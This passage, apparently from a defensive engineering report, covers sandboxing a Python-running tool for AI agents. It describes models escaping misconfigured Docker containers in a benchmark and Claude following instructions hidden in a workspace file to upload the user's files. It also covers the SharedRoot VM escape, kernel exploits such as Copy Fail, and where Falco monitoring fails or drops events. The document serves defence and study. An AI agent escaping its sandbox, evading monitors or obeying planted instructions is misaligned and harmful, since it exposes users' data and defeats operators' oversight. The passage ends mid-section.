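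The second barrier has also had a flaw. Vulners' *gVisor Sentry Invalid Access Vulnerability* records that the Sentry's seccomp filter once allowed the system call that renames files. gVisor did not yet confine the Sentry to its own directory, so an attacker who controlled the Sentry could have renamed files on the host. By 2020, the Sentry had the nearly empty root directory that Voznika describes, which would have limited the damage from such a mistake in the filter.

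CVE-2025-2713, which became public in March 2025, has the highest severity score of these flaws. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025), runsc handled file permissions incorrectly and briefly ran with root-like privileges after it started, which let unprivileged users read or change restricted files. OSV scores it 7.8, while Mondoo scores it 6.8 under a newer scoring system.

The danger from CVE-2025-2713 came from people or programs that could already run commands on the host. Neither source describes it as a sandbox escape. gVisor drops its privileges before it runs any untrusted code, so a run_python script would start too late to use the flaw. Installing gVisor does, however, add another privileged program to the host, which the operator has to keep up to date.

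None of these records describes a script taking over a host machine. That is encouraging, because Google has used gVisor in its public cloud services for years and gVisor's developers continuously test the Sentry with random inputs. But there have been few public attempts to break gVisor with current AI models.

### What host files, devices and GPUs expose

gVisor controls how a script makes requests, but the container's settings still determine which files and networks it may use. In a writable host folder, a script can change files through the Gofer or the Sentry without exploiting anything. The read-only mounts and network limits of the hardened command therefore remain necessary.

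Root privileges matter less in gVisor than in an ordinary container. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, a demonstration with three AI agents, Perot and Chen (2026) give one container every capability and explain that these apply only inside the sandbox. This lets them run Docker in gVisor, so an agent can build and start containers without controlling the host's Docker installation. An agent that builds images from strangers' code could use this design instead of a privileged container.

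In the demonstration, Perot and Chen turn on optional features in gVisor's normal runtime, including raw sockets, access to Unix sockets on the host machine and access to graphics processors (GPUs). Every container that uses the runtime gets these features, even if it doesn't need them. The demonstration also installs a second runtime for Docker with its own settings. An operator could use the same method to keep a plain runtime for run_python and a more permissive one for the few containers that need it.

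If an operator mounts the host's Docker socket, a Unix socket, in a gVisor container and enables the `--host-uds` option to make it work, the script gets the same control of Docker as it would in an ordinary container. It can even start new containers without gVisor.

GPU access weakens the separation between the Sentry and the host kernel. On a default installation, the Sentry exposes few devices. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 15 entries in its device directory, compared with 268 in the ordinary container. The Sentry has no GPU driver of its own, so a feature called nvproxy forwards requests to NVIDIA's driver in the host kernel. The script may then be able to reach a flaw in that driver. Perot and Chen allow all of the driver's capabilities, but an operator who only needs the GPU for calculations can allow fewer. run_python adds up sales figures, so it doesn't need nvproxy.

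### Attacks that happen before gVisor starts

Other software prepares the container before gVisor takes over. In Kubernetes and Docker, this includes containerd, which manages images and calls the runtime. In June 2026, Google reported several serious flaws in containerd. One (CVE-2026-53488) could let a label in an image trigger a command on the host, and another (CVE-2026-53492) could add host folders and devices to a container.

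Google Cloud notes that containerd processes these labels and device settings on the host before it starts the gVisor sandbox. gVisor therefore cannot intervene. The attacker needs permission to create pods, which a script in run_python should not have. A server that creates pods from settings supplied by a model would be more exposed.

On Kubernetes, gVisor creates one sandbox per pod, so all the containers in a pod share a Sentry. If an operator puts run_python in the same pod as a container that holds a database password, a script that takes over the Sentry can reach the password without escaping to the host. The two containers therefore belong in separate pods.

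### Compatibility

Programs can fail in gVisor if the Sentry lacks a Linux feature or behaves slightly differently from Linux. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) compared the same coding task under runc and gVisor 74,379 times and found gVisor compatibility problems in about 1.7% of cases. They worked with the gVisor project to fix them.

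| Test set | Cases | Passed under runc | Passed under gVisor before fixes | Passed under gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| All ten sets | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

The overall figures support the engineers' conclusion that gVisor now runs these tasks about as well as runc. gVisor's slightly higher final score is probably chance, since some tests fail at random under either runtime. SWE-smith makes up more than half of the cases and had few problems to begin with, so the overall figures understate the differences elsewhere, such as in Multi-SWE-RL, where gVisor lost more than seven percentage points before the fixes.

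The final scores may also somewhat overstate how well untested software would run, because Tencent fixed problems found in these tests and then reran the same tests. Other programs could reveal different gaps. The failures were concentrated in a few projects, and a single fix often repaired hundreds of cases, so an operator may see no problems or find that one important library always fails.

The Sentry had some gaps that were easy to miss. It lacked a system call for copying part of a file and a settings file in /proc that some Python libraries read. An error in how it reported events made tmux, a terminal program that many agents use, occupy 96.6% of a processor core while idle. Tencent's engineers contributed fixes for these and other problems. Perot and Chen also had to assign fixed network addresses to a group of containers because Docker Compose's usual way of looking up container names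 did not work with gVisor's network stack.

For run_python, the simplest precaution is to run a set of typical scripts under both runtimes and compare the results. Tan and colleagues recommend this because faulty tests caused many failures that they first blamed on gVisor.

gVisor's developers continue to close such gaps. In September 2026, they added support for systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux distributions. Each new feature makes gVisor more useful, but it also adds code to the Sentry that a hostile script can attack.

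### Speed

A script that mostly calculates should run at close to normal speed, because its instructions run directly on the processor. A program slows down when it makes many system calls, such as when installing packages, searching a folder of small files or starting many short processes. Each call has to go to the Sentry and back, and the Sentry may make its own calls to complete it.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran a short script that loads pandas, a data-analysis library, 100 times in gVisor and 100 times in an ordinary container. The Sentry made about 1.3 million calls to the host kernel, compared with about 0.9 million from the ordinary container. Importing a Python library opens many files, so even a script that only adds three numbers can cause thousands of calls before the addition. The researchers did not measure how long the calls took, so these numbers do not show how much slower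 the script was.

Slower system calls can also expose timing bugs in other software. Tencent's engineers found that a build of an Android email program often failed under gVisor because one step deleted a folder while another was still writing to it. The build also failed in five of seven attempts under runc, so gVisor had not caused the bug, though it made the overlap more likely. Running the two steps one after the other fixed the bug.

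Starting a fresh sandbox for every script adds another delay, which gVisor can reduce by saving a running sandbox to files and restoring it later. The operator of run_python could start Python, load the data-analysis libraries, save the sandbox and restore a clean copy for each script. gVisor's *Blog* gives the project's own measurements from November 2026 for a sandbox with 2 GiB of memory:

| Where the saved files were | Earlier restore time | New restore time |
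|---|---|---|
| Slow disk | 5,106 ms | 939 ms |
| Host machine's page cache | 651 ms | 71 ms |

In the slower case, the restore now reads data as fast as the disk can supply it. A busy service that restores the same files repeatedly would usually get the faster restore, as long as the host has enough spare memory to keep those files in its page cache. A delay of 71 milliseconds is short compared with the time a model takes to write a script.

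The saved files contain everything in the sandbox's memory, including any passwords or customer data. An operator who plans to reuse them should save the sandbox before it receives a user's data. The operator should also protect the files from changes, because every restored copy runs the code they contain.

### The move to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation

On 2 October 2026, the gVisor project, which Google had led since its release, announced that it was being donated to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). According to the announcement, the governance model is "shifting accordingly". Projects that join the CNCF normally transfer their trademarks to it and adopt published rules that let people from several companies become maintainers.

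The donation could reassure companies that depend on gVisor but compete with Google, and it may encourage more outside contributions like Tencent's. It does not by itself change the Sentry's code or restrictions, and gVisor remains open source, as it has been since 2018. Over time, the new governance will affect security mainly through who reviews changes to the Sentry and how quickly they release fixes.

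## When is a virtual machine a stronger boundary?

gVisor protects the host kernel by handling a script's system calls in a newly written program. A virtual machine gives the script a complete Linux kernel of its own, the guest kernel, and relies on the processor to keep that kernel out of the host machine's memory. A microVM is a virtual machine with few features and a short start-up time. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, is the best-known program for running them.

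### What separates the guest from the host

Modern processors have a mode for virtual machines in which the guest kernel keeps its usual powers over its own programs, but the processor translates every memory address the guest uses through a second set of tables that only the host can change. An attacker who controls the guest kernel can rewrite the guest's own tables, but can't add an entry that leads to the host's memory.

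A hypervisor is the software that manages virtual machines. On Linux it usually has two parts. KVM, a component of the host kernel, sets up the tables and starts and stops the guest. An ordinary program, such as Firecracker or QEMU, provides virtual devices. QEMU can emulate a large range of hardware, and a guest can attack any device the operator has enabled. Firecracker provides only a few devices, mainly a disk, a network card and a console. It is written in Rust, which, like Go, normally prevents memory errors.

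Suppose a script in a Firecracker microVM reads the sales spreadsheet:

1. Python makes the system calls to open and read the file, and the guest kernel handles them.
2. If the data is not in the guest's own page cache, the guest kernel requests it from the virtual disk. It writes the request in memory that Firecracker can read, then signals the device.
3. The signal makes the processor leave the guest and return control to KVM, which alerts Firecracker.
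4. Firecracker reads the data from a file on the host machine that holds the disk's contents, and copies it into the guest's memory.

The script can make hundreds of system calls, but the guest can send the host only a few kinds of request. To escape, an attacker normally has to become root in the guest and then exploit a flaw in a virtual device, in KVM or in the processor. Firecracker usually runs as an unprivileged user behind its own seccomp filter, so an attacker who takes over a device still has to break out of a restricted process. A flaw in KVM, such as the July 2026 one mentioned earlier, can bypass that restriction because KVM is part of the host kernel.

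| | Ordinary container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What handles the script's system calls | Host kernel | The Sentry | Guest kernel |
| What a typical Linux kernel exploit gains | Control of the host | Usually nothing | Control of the guest |
| What the attacker has to break next | Nothing | Not applicable | Virtual devices or KVM |
| Virtualization hardware | Not needed | Optional | Needed |

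An attacker can often become root in the guest easily, because the guest kernel is ordinary Linux and public exploits work on it until someone patches it. Operators should therefore rely mainly on limits that the host enforces, since an attacker who exploits one guest kernel flaw can remove limits that exist only inside the guest.

Kata Containers, an open-source project, lets operators run existing container images in virtual machines. Like gVisor, it replaces runc. In Kubernetes it starts one virtual machine per pod, and a small program inside the guest creates the pod's containers. Those containers share the guest kernel, much as the containers in a gVisor pod share a Sentry. Kata can use several programs to run its virtual machines, including QEMU and Firecracker. Firecracker held up better than QEMU in the informal tests by Trail of Bits.

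### Copy Fail inside a microVM

E2B, a company that runs sandboxes for AI agents, puts each sandbox in its own Firecracker microVM. The day after Copy Fail became public, its head of engineering, Srnka, wrote that the flaw did not affect the service because every sandbox has a separate kernel, memory and page cache (*E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*). E2B also builds its guest kernels without the faulty encryption module, because agents do not need it.

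Without the module, the attack fails at once. If E2B had included it, a script could have altered cached files inside its own microVM and become root there. In run_python, that script could then have taken over the server, read its secrets and falsified later results. But the altered pages would have stayed in the guest's memory, so other customers' sandboxes would not have been affected. To reach the host, the attacker would also have needed to escape Firecracker.

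E2B sells this service, so it has an interest in the comparison with container-based rivals. Customers can test one part of its statement by trying to create an AF_ALG socket in a sandbox. The separate page cache follows from how virtual machines work, and it would have removed Daytona's worst concern, which arose because its customers shared host kernels. The same reasoning applies to any service that gives each customer a separate virtual machine, but not to one that runs several customers' containers in the same virtual machine.

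Srnka advises services that run untrusted code in containers to block AF_ALG sockets even after patching, since almost no legitimate program uses them.

### SharedRoot

In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that a virtual machine gives little protection if it shares too many of the host's files. They tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. On a Mac, Cowork could run the agent's commands in a local Linux virtual machine and share the folders the user had selected with it. Each session ran as a temporary unprivileged user behind a seccomp filter.

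According to the researchers' account in The Hacker News, Cowork had also mounted the Mac's entire file system in the virtual machine with write access. Only root in the guest could reach this mount, so keeping the agent away from the user's other files depended on the guest kernel. The hypervisor would pass on any file request from guest root.

The researchers became root using pedit COW (CVE-2026-46331), a flaw in the part of Linux that edits network packets as they pass through. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that the kernel mishandles copy-on-write there, so a process can write outside its permitted area and into the shared page cache. As in Copy Fail, this lets the attacker alter a file that a privileged program uses.

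An ordinary user can't normally configure packet editing, but Cowork's virtual machine let a session create its own user and network namespaces, where the session had the necessary network privileges. A rule against creating these namespaces, like the one in Docker's default seccomp profile, would probably have blocked this route.

Accomplish AI connected one folder to Cowork, sent the agent a short message and watched it read and write files elsewhere on the Mac without a permission prompt. The agent had the same access as the logged-in Mac user, including to SSH keys and cloud credentials, and did not have to attack Apple's hypervisor. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people had been running Cowork locally.

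Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published two months earlier, described a narrower mount, limited to the user's workspace and a settings folder, and stated that "nothing else on the host is visible." That passage describes the first version of Cowork, and the wider mount may have come later. Or the statement may have been true for the unprivileged user but not for guest root. Either way, SharedRoot defeated the stated aim of keeping a compromised agent inside the workspace.

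Accomplish AI recommends disabling unprivileged user namespaces, tightening the seccomp filter and preventing the guest from loading kernel modules automatically. It also recommends sharing only the folders the user has connected, or at least making the wider mount read-only. Narrowing the mount is the most important change because it still works after an attacker becomes guest root. A read-only mount of the whole disk would prevent tampering, but a script could still steal the user's keys.

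Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI argues that patching faster would not solve the problem, because another kernel flaw will soon follow the last one. The run of page-cache flaws in 2026 supports his argument. Patching the guest still stops attackers who have only public exploits, but that would be a weak reason to keep such a mount.

### Did Anthropic fix it?

Press reports conflict on whether the flaw was fixed. The Hacker News first describes it as patched, but later in the same article reports that Anthropic closed the researchers' report as "informative" without issuing a fix. The Next Web also reports no direct fix. Techzine refers to people who used Cowork locally before "Anthropic's update".

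The accounts are consistent if the update is the new version of Cowork, which runs the agent in the cloud by default. That change protects users who accept the default, because the virtual machine is no longer on their Mac. It doesn't fix the local mode. Both The Hacker News and The Next Web report that people who still run the agent locally remain exposed, so a recent version number doesn't prove that they are protected.

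Anthropic also declined to treat a separate report about Cowork on Windows as a security issue, and its position is stronger in this case. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes how researchers at Armadin, another security company, ran commands as root in the virtual machine and removed its network restrictions. The attacker had to be running code on the Windows host already, and someone who can do that can usually read the user's files without entering the virtual machine. The attack also went from the host into the guest. The escape in the headline was from a smaller sandbox inside the virtual machine.

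### Programs that stay outside

Cowork runs only the agent's code execution in a virtual machine. The original design put the whole agent program there, so a failure during start-up made Cowork unusable. Anthropic later moved the program that runs the model to the host. Anthropic considers the loss of security small, because the virtual machine still limits which files and networks the agent's code can access.

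Anthropic also moved local MCP servers from the virtual machine to the host. They had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, had broken when the guest changed, and could not work with local programs such as databases. Cowork now treats them like other software the user installs. A local run_python server added to Cowork would therefore run its scripts outside the virtual machine, unless the operator sandboxed it separately.

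### Leaks through permitted connections

A script inside a sound virtual machine can still send data out through any connection the operator permits. In one reported case, a malicious file in a Cowork workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's Anthropic API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network allowlist permitted the upload because Cowork needs to contact Anthropic to function.

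Anthropic responded with a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests with the session's own token. This blocks requests that use the attacker's key, which checking the destination alone could not do. But because the proxy runs in the guest, an attacker who becomes guest root through a flaw like pedit COW might be able to interfere with it and defeat the fix.

Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in microVMs, had two flaws of this general kind. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) records that the product applied its network allowlist to web traffic but not to domain name lookups, so a script could leak data in the names it looked up. A domain name holds at most 253 characters, so leaking a large spreadsheet would be slow, but a password would easily fit in one name. OSV gives the flaw a medium score of 5.7, and Docker fixed it in version 0.33.0.

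The other flaw, CVE-2026-136998, involved credentials that Docker kept out of the microVM. A proxy on the host machine added them to outgoing requests, so the agent could use a service without holding its key. Developers could install third-party "agent kits", which configure an agent and its connections. According to PCQuest, a changed kit could make the proxy send a credential to an unapproved destination without asking the developer for approval again.

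The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs demonstrated it with a test Anthropic credential. PCQuest reports no confirmed widespread attacks. Docker released the fix in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026, and the proxy now enforces the approved destinations. The update doesn't protect keys that have already leaked, so developers who used an untrusted kit should also replace their keys.

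A credential proxy is still safer than giving the script the key, but it has to check the destination each time it adds the key to a request. A configuration file that someone else can change should not be able to affect the result of that check.

### When Kata attached the host's disk

The software that starts a virtual machine can also attach the wrong disk to it. In CVE-2026-24054, when a container image was malformed or had no layers, the image manager containerd supplied an empty folder on the host machine in place of the missing files. Kata treated the folder as a disk and attached the physical disk that held it to the guest.

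Two kernels could then manage the same file system without coordinating. Each might assign the same internal record to a different file, which damages data. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-24054* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum score of 10.0 and calls it a sandbox escape. The flaw's published description is narrower, mentioning file-system errors on the host and a disk that may become read-only, and the score includes no loss of confidentiality. The flaw could stop or corrupt a host machine, but this evidence does not show that an attacker could use it to read the host's files or run code there.

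Kata's developers fixed the error in version 3.26.0. The update was urgent for services that start images chosen by customers or agents. Scripts cannot trigger the error if the operator builds the run_python image and sets its name in advance.

### Edera's test of its own product

In its SandboxEscapeBench test, Edera, which sells microVMs, deliberately configured a pod as insecurely as it could, with privileged mode, a request to share the host's processes and a mount of the host's whole file system. This pod is the most useful part of Edera's account because it tests the boundary itself and not just the age of the guest kernel.

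Edera reports that the product ignored the request to share processes. The pod could change the setting that decides which program handles a crash, a known way to escape a container, but the change affected only the guest kernel. However, the pod could use the mounted file system to read the host's password file and alter the host's scheduled jobs. The SharedRoot researchers found a similar weakness in Cowork, where Cowork's maker, not the operator, had created the mount and users had no reason to suspect it.

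Edera's comparison with Docker is less fair. Edera claims in a heading that language models "escaped Docker 18 times", but 18 is the number of scenarios, and the models escaped in only about half of their runs. Edera also blames the shared kernel, not misconfiguration, for all the escapes, although eight of the tasks depend on a setting that an operator can leave off. It did not test a hardened, patched container next to its own product, so its figures don't show how much a careful operator would gain by switching.

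### Choosing between a microVM and gVisor

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) favours strong isolation for AI agents but leaves room for judgement. It published interim advice on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will later replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC advises always running agents in a sandbox, Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. It ranks the isolation of computing resources on a scale from an agent running unprotected beside other work to dedicated hardware.

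The NCSC also recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration. For a virtual machine, these checks should cover what guest root can reach, because a test from the agent's unprivileged account would have missed the mount behind SharedRoot. NVIDIA advises operators to use virtualization (a microVM, Kata or a full virtual machine) to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's.

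A microVM is a good choice for run_python when strangers supply the code, the machine holds other customers' data and the hardware supports it. Scripts also get a real Linux kernel, so they avoid the compatibility gaps that Tencent found in gVisor. But many rented servers are already virtual machines, and the provider may not allow another virtual machine inside them, or may offer it only at reduced speed. gVisor's default method works on such servers.

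Overhead can also be a reason to choose gVisor. Each microVM needs memory for its own kernel and page cache, and giving every short script a fresh sandbox means starting or restoring a whole guest each time. Anthropic uses both kinds of boundary. Code that Claude runs for the claude.ai website goes into temporary gVisor containers on Anthropic's own servers, where it can't reach the user's files. Cowork's local mode uses a virtual machine because it runs on the user's computer, where those files are stored, and many of its users can't judge whether a shell command is safe.

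Virtual machines also make monitoring harder. Companies that evaluated Cowork asked why their endpoint detection software, which watches employees' computers for signs of attack, could not inspect the agent's activity. From the host, the software could see only the virtual machine's process, not the programs inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. An operator who wants immediate alerts about individual programs usually has to run a monitor inside the virtual machine, where an attacker who becomes root may be able to switch it off.

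## What can Falco detect, and can it stop an escape?

Falco is an open-source monitor that records the system calls of running programs and raises an alert when a call matches a rule. Sysdig created it, and the CNCF now hosts it. Unlike the defences described so far, Falco does not refuse a script's requests or keep them away from the host kernel. It can alert an operator that a script has done something unusual, but a person or another program has to act on the alert.

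### From system call to alert

Falco normally runs on the host machine, outside the containers it monitors. When a script in run_python opens a file, the event passes through these steps, according to Falco's documentation:

1. The kernel carries out the system call. At fixed points in its code, known as tracepoints, it runs a small probe that Falco has attached. The probe copies the call's name, arguments and result into a buffer.
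2. Falco's main program reads the event from the buffer. It keeps a table of running processes, from which it adds details such as the command line, the parent process and the user.
3. A plugin adds the container's name and image, which it gets from the container runtime.
4. Falco compares the event with its rules.
5. If a rule matches, Falco produces an alert, which it can send over HTTP to another system.

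The probe usually uses eBPF, a more capable successor to the BPF language of seccomp filters. Before loading an eBPF program, the kernel checks that it ends and uses memory safely. On older kernels, Falco can instead use a kernel module, which the kernel does not check in this way.

Operators should send Falco's alerts to another machine immediately, because an attacker who gains root on the host can stop Falco and delete its local records.

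*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) points out that Falco's rules only produce alerts, and that Falco receives a call after the kernel has executed it. Even an instant alert therefore comes too late to block that call. Falco also used to record the start of most calls, but its developers removed those events to improve performance.

### A rule for run_python

The day after Copy Fail became public, Michael Clark (2026) of Sysdig published a tested Falco rule for the AF_ALG sockets that the attack needs. His rule covers the whole machine, so it includes a list of disk-encryption programs that may open such sockets. A script that adds up sales figures has no need for one, so a rule for run_python alone can be simpler:

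```yaml
- rule: Kernel crypto socket in run_python
  desc: A process in the run_python container opened an AF_ALG socket
  condition: >
    container.image.repository endswith "run-python"
    and evt.type = socket
    and (evt.rawarg.domain = 38 or evt.arg.domain contains AF_ALG)
    and evt.rawres >= 0
  output: >
    AF_ALG socket opened in run_python
    (process=%proc.name pid=%proc.vpid command=%proc.cmdline
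    parent=%proc.pname user=%user.name container=%container.name)
  priority: CRITICAL
  tags: [container, CVE-2026-31431]
```

The condition matches when a process in a container made from the run-python image creates a socket in the AF_ALG family and the call succeeds (a failed call returns a negative number). The `output` lines define the alert's text, in which Falco replaces each name after a percent sign with the value from the event.

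On a host with Docker's updated profiles, the kernel refuses to create the socket, so this rule doesn't fire. An operator can remove the `evt.rawres` line to get alerts about refused attempts too. This is worthwhile for run_python because even a failed attempt is suspicious. The operator should test that refused calls produce an alert on that machine.

If the published Copy Fail script ran on an unprotected host, the alert would identify the process and its container. It would not show which file the attacker chose, whether the write succeeded or whether the attacker became root. Falco's rules about changed files would miss the four-byte write, because it bypasses the system calls that normally write to files. A harmless program that used the socket for encryption would trigger the same alert.

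The alert may not contain the script either, since the command line might show only "python" and a temporary file name. The MCP server should log each script's process ID with the tool call that started it. Falco's `proc.vpid` field gives the process ID inside the container, so an investigator can match the alert to the server's log entry.

*Elastic's Potential Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) Exploitation via AF_ALG Socket* describes an alternative rule that requires more evidence. It looks for a burst of suspicious calls by an ordinary user, followed by a program running as root when the person who logged in is not root. This is a better sign of a successful attack on a normal user account, but the rule would probably miss an attack in run_python, because the script is already root in its container under Docker's default settings, and an altered su cannot give it root under the hardened settings.

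### Is an alert fast enough?

Srinivasan and Paramadilok (2026) timed a Falco alert and the direct killing of a container in separate tests for *CUSTOS*, a study of how automated responses destroy evidence. *eBPF-PATROL* (2025) describes a research tool that decides during a call whether to block it, and reports the time from interception to decision.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| eBPF-PATROL decides on a system call | 0.023 milliseconds on average |
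| Direct killing of a container | About 9 milliseconds |
| Falco alert | About 690 milliseconds |
| Copy Fail gives an attacker root | "Within seconds", according to Clark |
| Elastic's rule | Runs every 5 minutes |

If a program killed the container as soon as the Falco alert arrived, the response would take about 0.7 seconds. That is probably too slow to stop the attacker from altering the page cache, because each four-byte write needs only a handful of system calls, which normally finish in well under a millisecond. The first altered bytes would be in the page cache long before the alert, and the attacker might already have finished. Clark's "within seconds" might suggest that such a response would be fast enough, but it is not a measurement.

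Falco has a better chance against an attacker who has to search for a weakness. An agent that explores a container may try several forbidden operations before one works, and an alert about the first attempt could arrive in time to prevent the escape. SandboxEscapeBench had no intrusion detection, so it does not show how often an alert would come in time.

### Automated responses

Falco Talon, a companion program for Kubernetes, carries out a chosen action when it receives a Falco alert. According to the Falco project, it can delete a pod, apply a network policy, record network traffic or drain a machine, which moves its pods elsewhere. Falco Talon is advertised as reacting "in milliseconds", but it can act only after the alert arrives.

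The right response depends on the attack. Blocking a pod's outgoing traffic could stop a script from stealing data, but it adds no protection for the hardened run_python, which has no network. After a suspected Copy Fail attack, deleting the container stops the script, but the host's cached copy of runc may still be altered, so it is safer to drain the machine and restart it before using it again.

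A response tool needs considerable power over the cluster. Falco Talon needs permission to update pods and machines across the cluster even to add a note to a pod. An attacker who took it over could therefore do a lot of damage. Automatic deletion can also help an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service, because anyone who can make the model run a suspicious script could shut down a shared run_python container for all its users. If each script has its own container, the response ends only that script.

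Killing a container quickly can destroy the evidence of what happened in it. Srinivasan and Paramadilok placed a piece of evidence in a container's memory, then started copying the memory and killing the container at the same moment. They lost the evidence in all 1,000 trials. When they finished the copy before killing the container, they kept the evidence in all 1,000. This took 0.14 seconds and about 10 megabytes per incident. That delay seems acceptable if the damage is probably already done, but not if the script is still sending data to an attacker. Falco can also record system activity when a rule matches, which preserves some evidence without copying the container's memory.

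Deleting the container does not stop the agent, which can send another script in its next call. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends preparing and rehearsing a single action that revokes the agent's identity, ends its sessions, blocks its network traffic and stops its running copies.

### Enforcement inside the kernel

Tetragon, another eBPF-based monitor, can act on an event inside the kernel without waiting for a separate program to read it. In Podala Narasimha's example, a sandbox should contain no service-account token, so Tetragon can kill any process there that tries to open the path where Kubernetes normally puts one.

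Killing a process does not undo a harmful operation that the kernel has already carried out. To prevent Copy Fail, an eBPF program has to refuse the AF_ALG socket at a point where the kernel still checks permission. Red Hat's emergency measure for OpenShift did this at the same checkpoints that AppArmor and SELinux use. An operator can load such a program while containers are running, whereas a new seccomp profile applies only to containers that start afterwards.

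A blocking rule needs more care than an alert because a mistake stops legitimate programs, as Docker's first response to Copy Fail did. Complicated rules are also difficult to implement in the kernel. According to Falco's documentation, a probe there has only the raw arguments of a call, can't easily relate one event to another, and slows the monitored program while it runs. Killing a process from within the kernel also leaves no time to save evidence first.

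*ActPlane* (2026) describes an enforcement tool for agents, which blocks forbidden operations with eBPF and explains the refusal to the agent. In tests on 361 safety tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it and slowed the work by 1.9 to 8.4%. The explanation helps an agent that hasn't been hijacked find a permitted way to do its task, but it may also help a hijacked one look for a way around the block. Since about a quarter of the unsafe behaviour still occurred, the tool can supplement a sandbox but shouldn't replace one.

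### What is normal behaviour for an agent?

The run_python tool may read one spreadsheet in the morning and start a dozen programs to test software in the afternoon. A monitor trained only on the morning's activity would raise alerts all afternoon.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harmless and malicious behaviour overlap. The researchers recorded 4,047 sessions in which an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 used its tools in a fresh container. Some sessions contained attacks, such as a tampered MCP server or hidden instructions in a file. A typical session produced about 3,500 system-call events.

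The researchers reduced each session to a set of numbers, such as how often it made each system call. On the measures that best revealed attacks, the median harmless session matched the median malicious one, and differences appeared only in roughly the top tenth of sessions. Detectors trained on these numbers could still tell attacks from ordinary work to a useful degree, and they generally did better when they also used the tool descriptions and the agent's transcript.

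These results support combining the two sources, but they do not show that a monitor can stop an attack. The detectors evaluated each session after it ended, and most of the attacks aimed to steal data or mislead the agent, not to escape from the container. *AgentSight* (2025) proposes using eBPF to collect both kinds of record from a running agent by reading its encrypted traffic and system calls.

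King and colleagues also had to match each event to the right session, so they gave every session its own container and recorder. In a check of 30 sessions run in groups of three, none of the 8,240 events was in the wrong record. When sessions share a run_python container, matching an alert to a conversation depends on the server's own logs.

*The National Research Platform* (2025) describes a shared research cluster where users run their own code. Its staff first looked for cryptocurrency miners using alerts about overloaded machines, but legitimate research often triggered these alerts. The staff switched to Falco so that they could write rules for specific malicious activity.

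The same approach suits run_python. The operator can't predict what a script will do, but does know what the sandbox forbids. A script in the hardened container doesn't need to mount a file system, create a namespace or open a kernel cryptography socket, whatever the user asked for, so rules for these actions should produce few false alarms. They will not catch a script that reads the permitted spreadsheet and returns a false total, because its system calls look like those of a script that returns the correct total.

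### False alarms and rules that fail

There is little good evidence on how many false alarms to expect. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, finds a shortage of representative data for testing intrusion detection in containers, so a rate measured on one system may not apply to another.

Falco can raise false alarms about legitimate software. According to the Falco 0.44.0 release notes from May 2026, its developers added exceptions for a database tool that triggered a rule about unexpected shells and for a security scanner that read sensitive files. Operators of agents will need more exceptions like these, because many coding agents routinely start shells.

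The same release fixed two rules that should have detected known attacks on sudo and Polkit, two programs that grant root privileges. The rules had not been firing because they checked a user ID that changes when a setuid program starts. Since a broken rule and a working rule with nothing to detect both produce no alerts, operators should test the rules they rely on most with Falco's event generator, which can perform a suspicious action and check that the expected rule fires.

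New rules can also arrive late. Falco 0.43.0 changed the automatic check for updated rules from every six hours to once a week, according to its release notes. Attackers were already using Copy Fail within days, so an operator who waited for the weekly check could have lacked the new rule during the most dangerous period. After a serious disclosure, it is better to install the new rule by hand.

### Dropped events and overhead

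If the kernel produces events faster than Falco can read them, the buffer fills and Falco loses some events, so it can't raise alerts about those. This happens mainly because a single thread processes the whole stream. Version 0.44.0 prepared the code for several threads but did not yet enable them.

According to Falco's documentation, fewer than about 1,000 events per second per processor usually cause no problem, while more than 3,000 are harder to handle. The documentation describes losing 1 to 2% of events on a few busy servers as acceptable. In *Introduce conditional kernel-side event filtering*, a GitHub discussion that began in 2023, one user's servers produced more than 21 million events per second. A Falco developer estimated that Falco could handle about 100,000 per second with acceptable losses.

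A busy run_python service could approach that limit. In the tests by Andronchik and Lokhmakov, a short script that loads pandas made about 9,000 system calls, so running ten such scripts a second would make about 90,000 calls a second. Falco would record fewer, because it can capture only the calls its rules need. The AF_ALG rule needs very few and rules about opened files need many, so an operator who can't process everything should give up the file rules first and keep those about new processes and unusual sockets. Falco's metrics show how many events it has dropped.

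The probe adds little overhead. In an example in Falco's documentation, it added about 0.4 microseconds to each system call, which would come to roughly 4 milliseconds for the pandas script. The main program uses more processor time. The user in the GitHub discussion had given Falco a whole processor core and still lost many events. *eBPF-PATROL* reports an overhead above 3% for Falco and below 2.5% for its own tool, but this comparison comes from a competitor.

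System-call monitors also have documented blind spots, even when they lose no events. Some come from limits on what a probe can record about a call, and others from the choice of which calls to monitor. The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

### What Falco misses inside gVisor and microVMs

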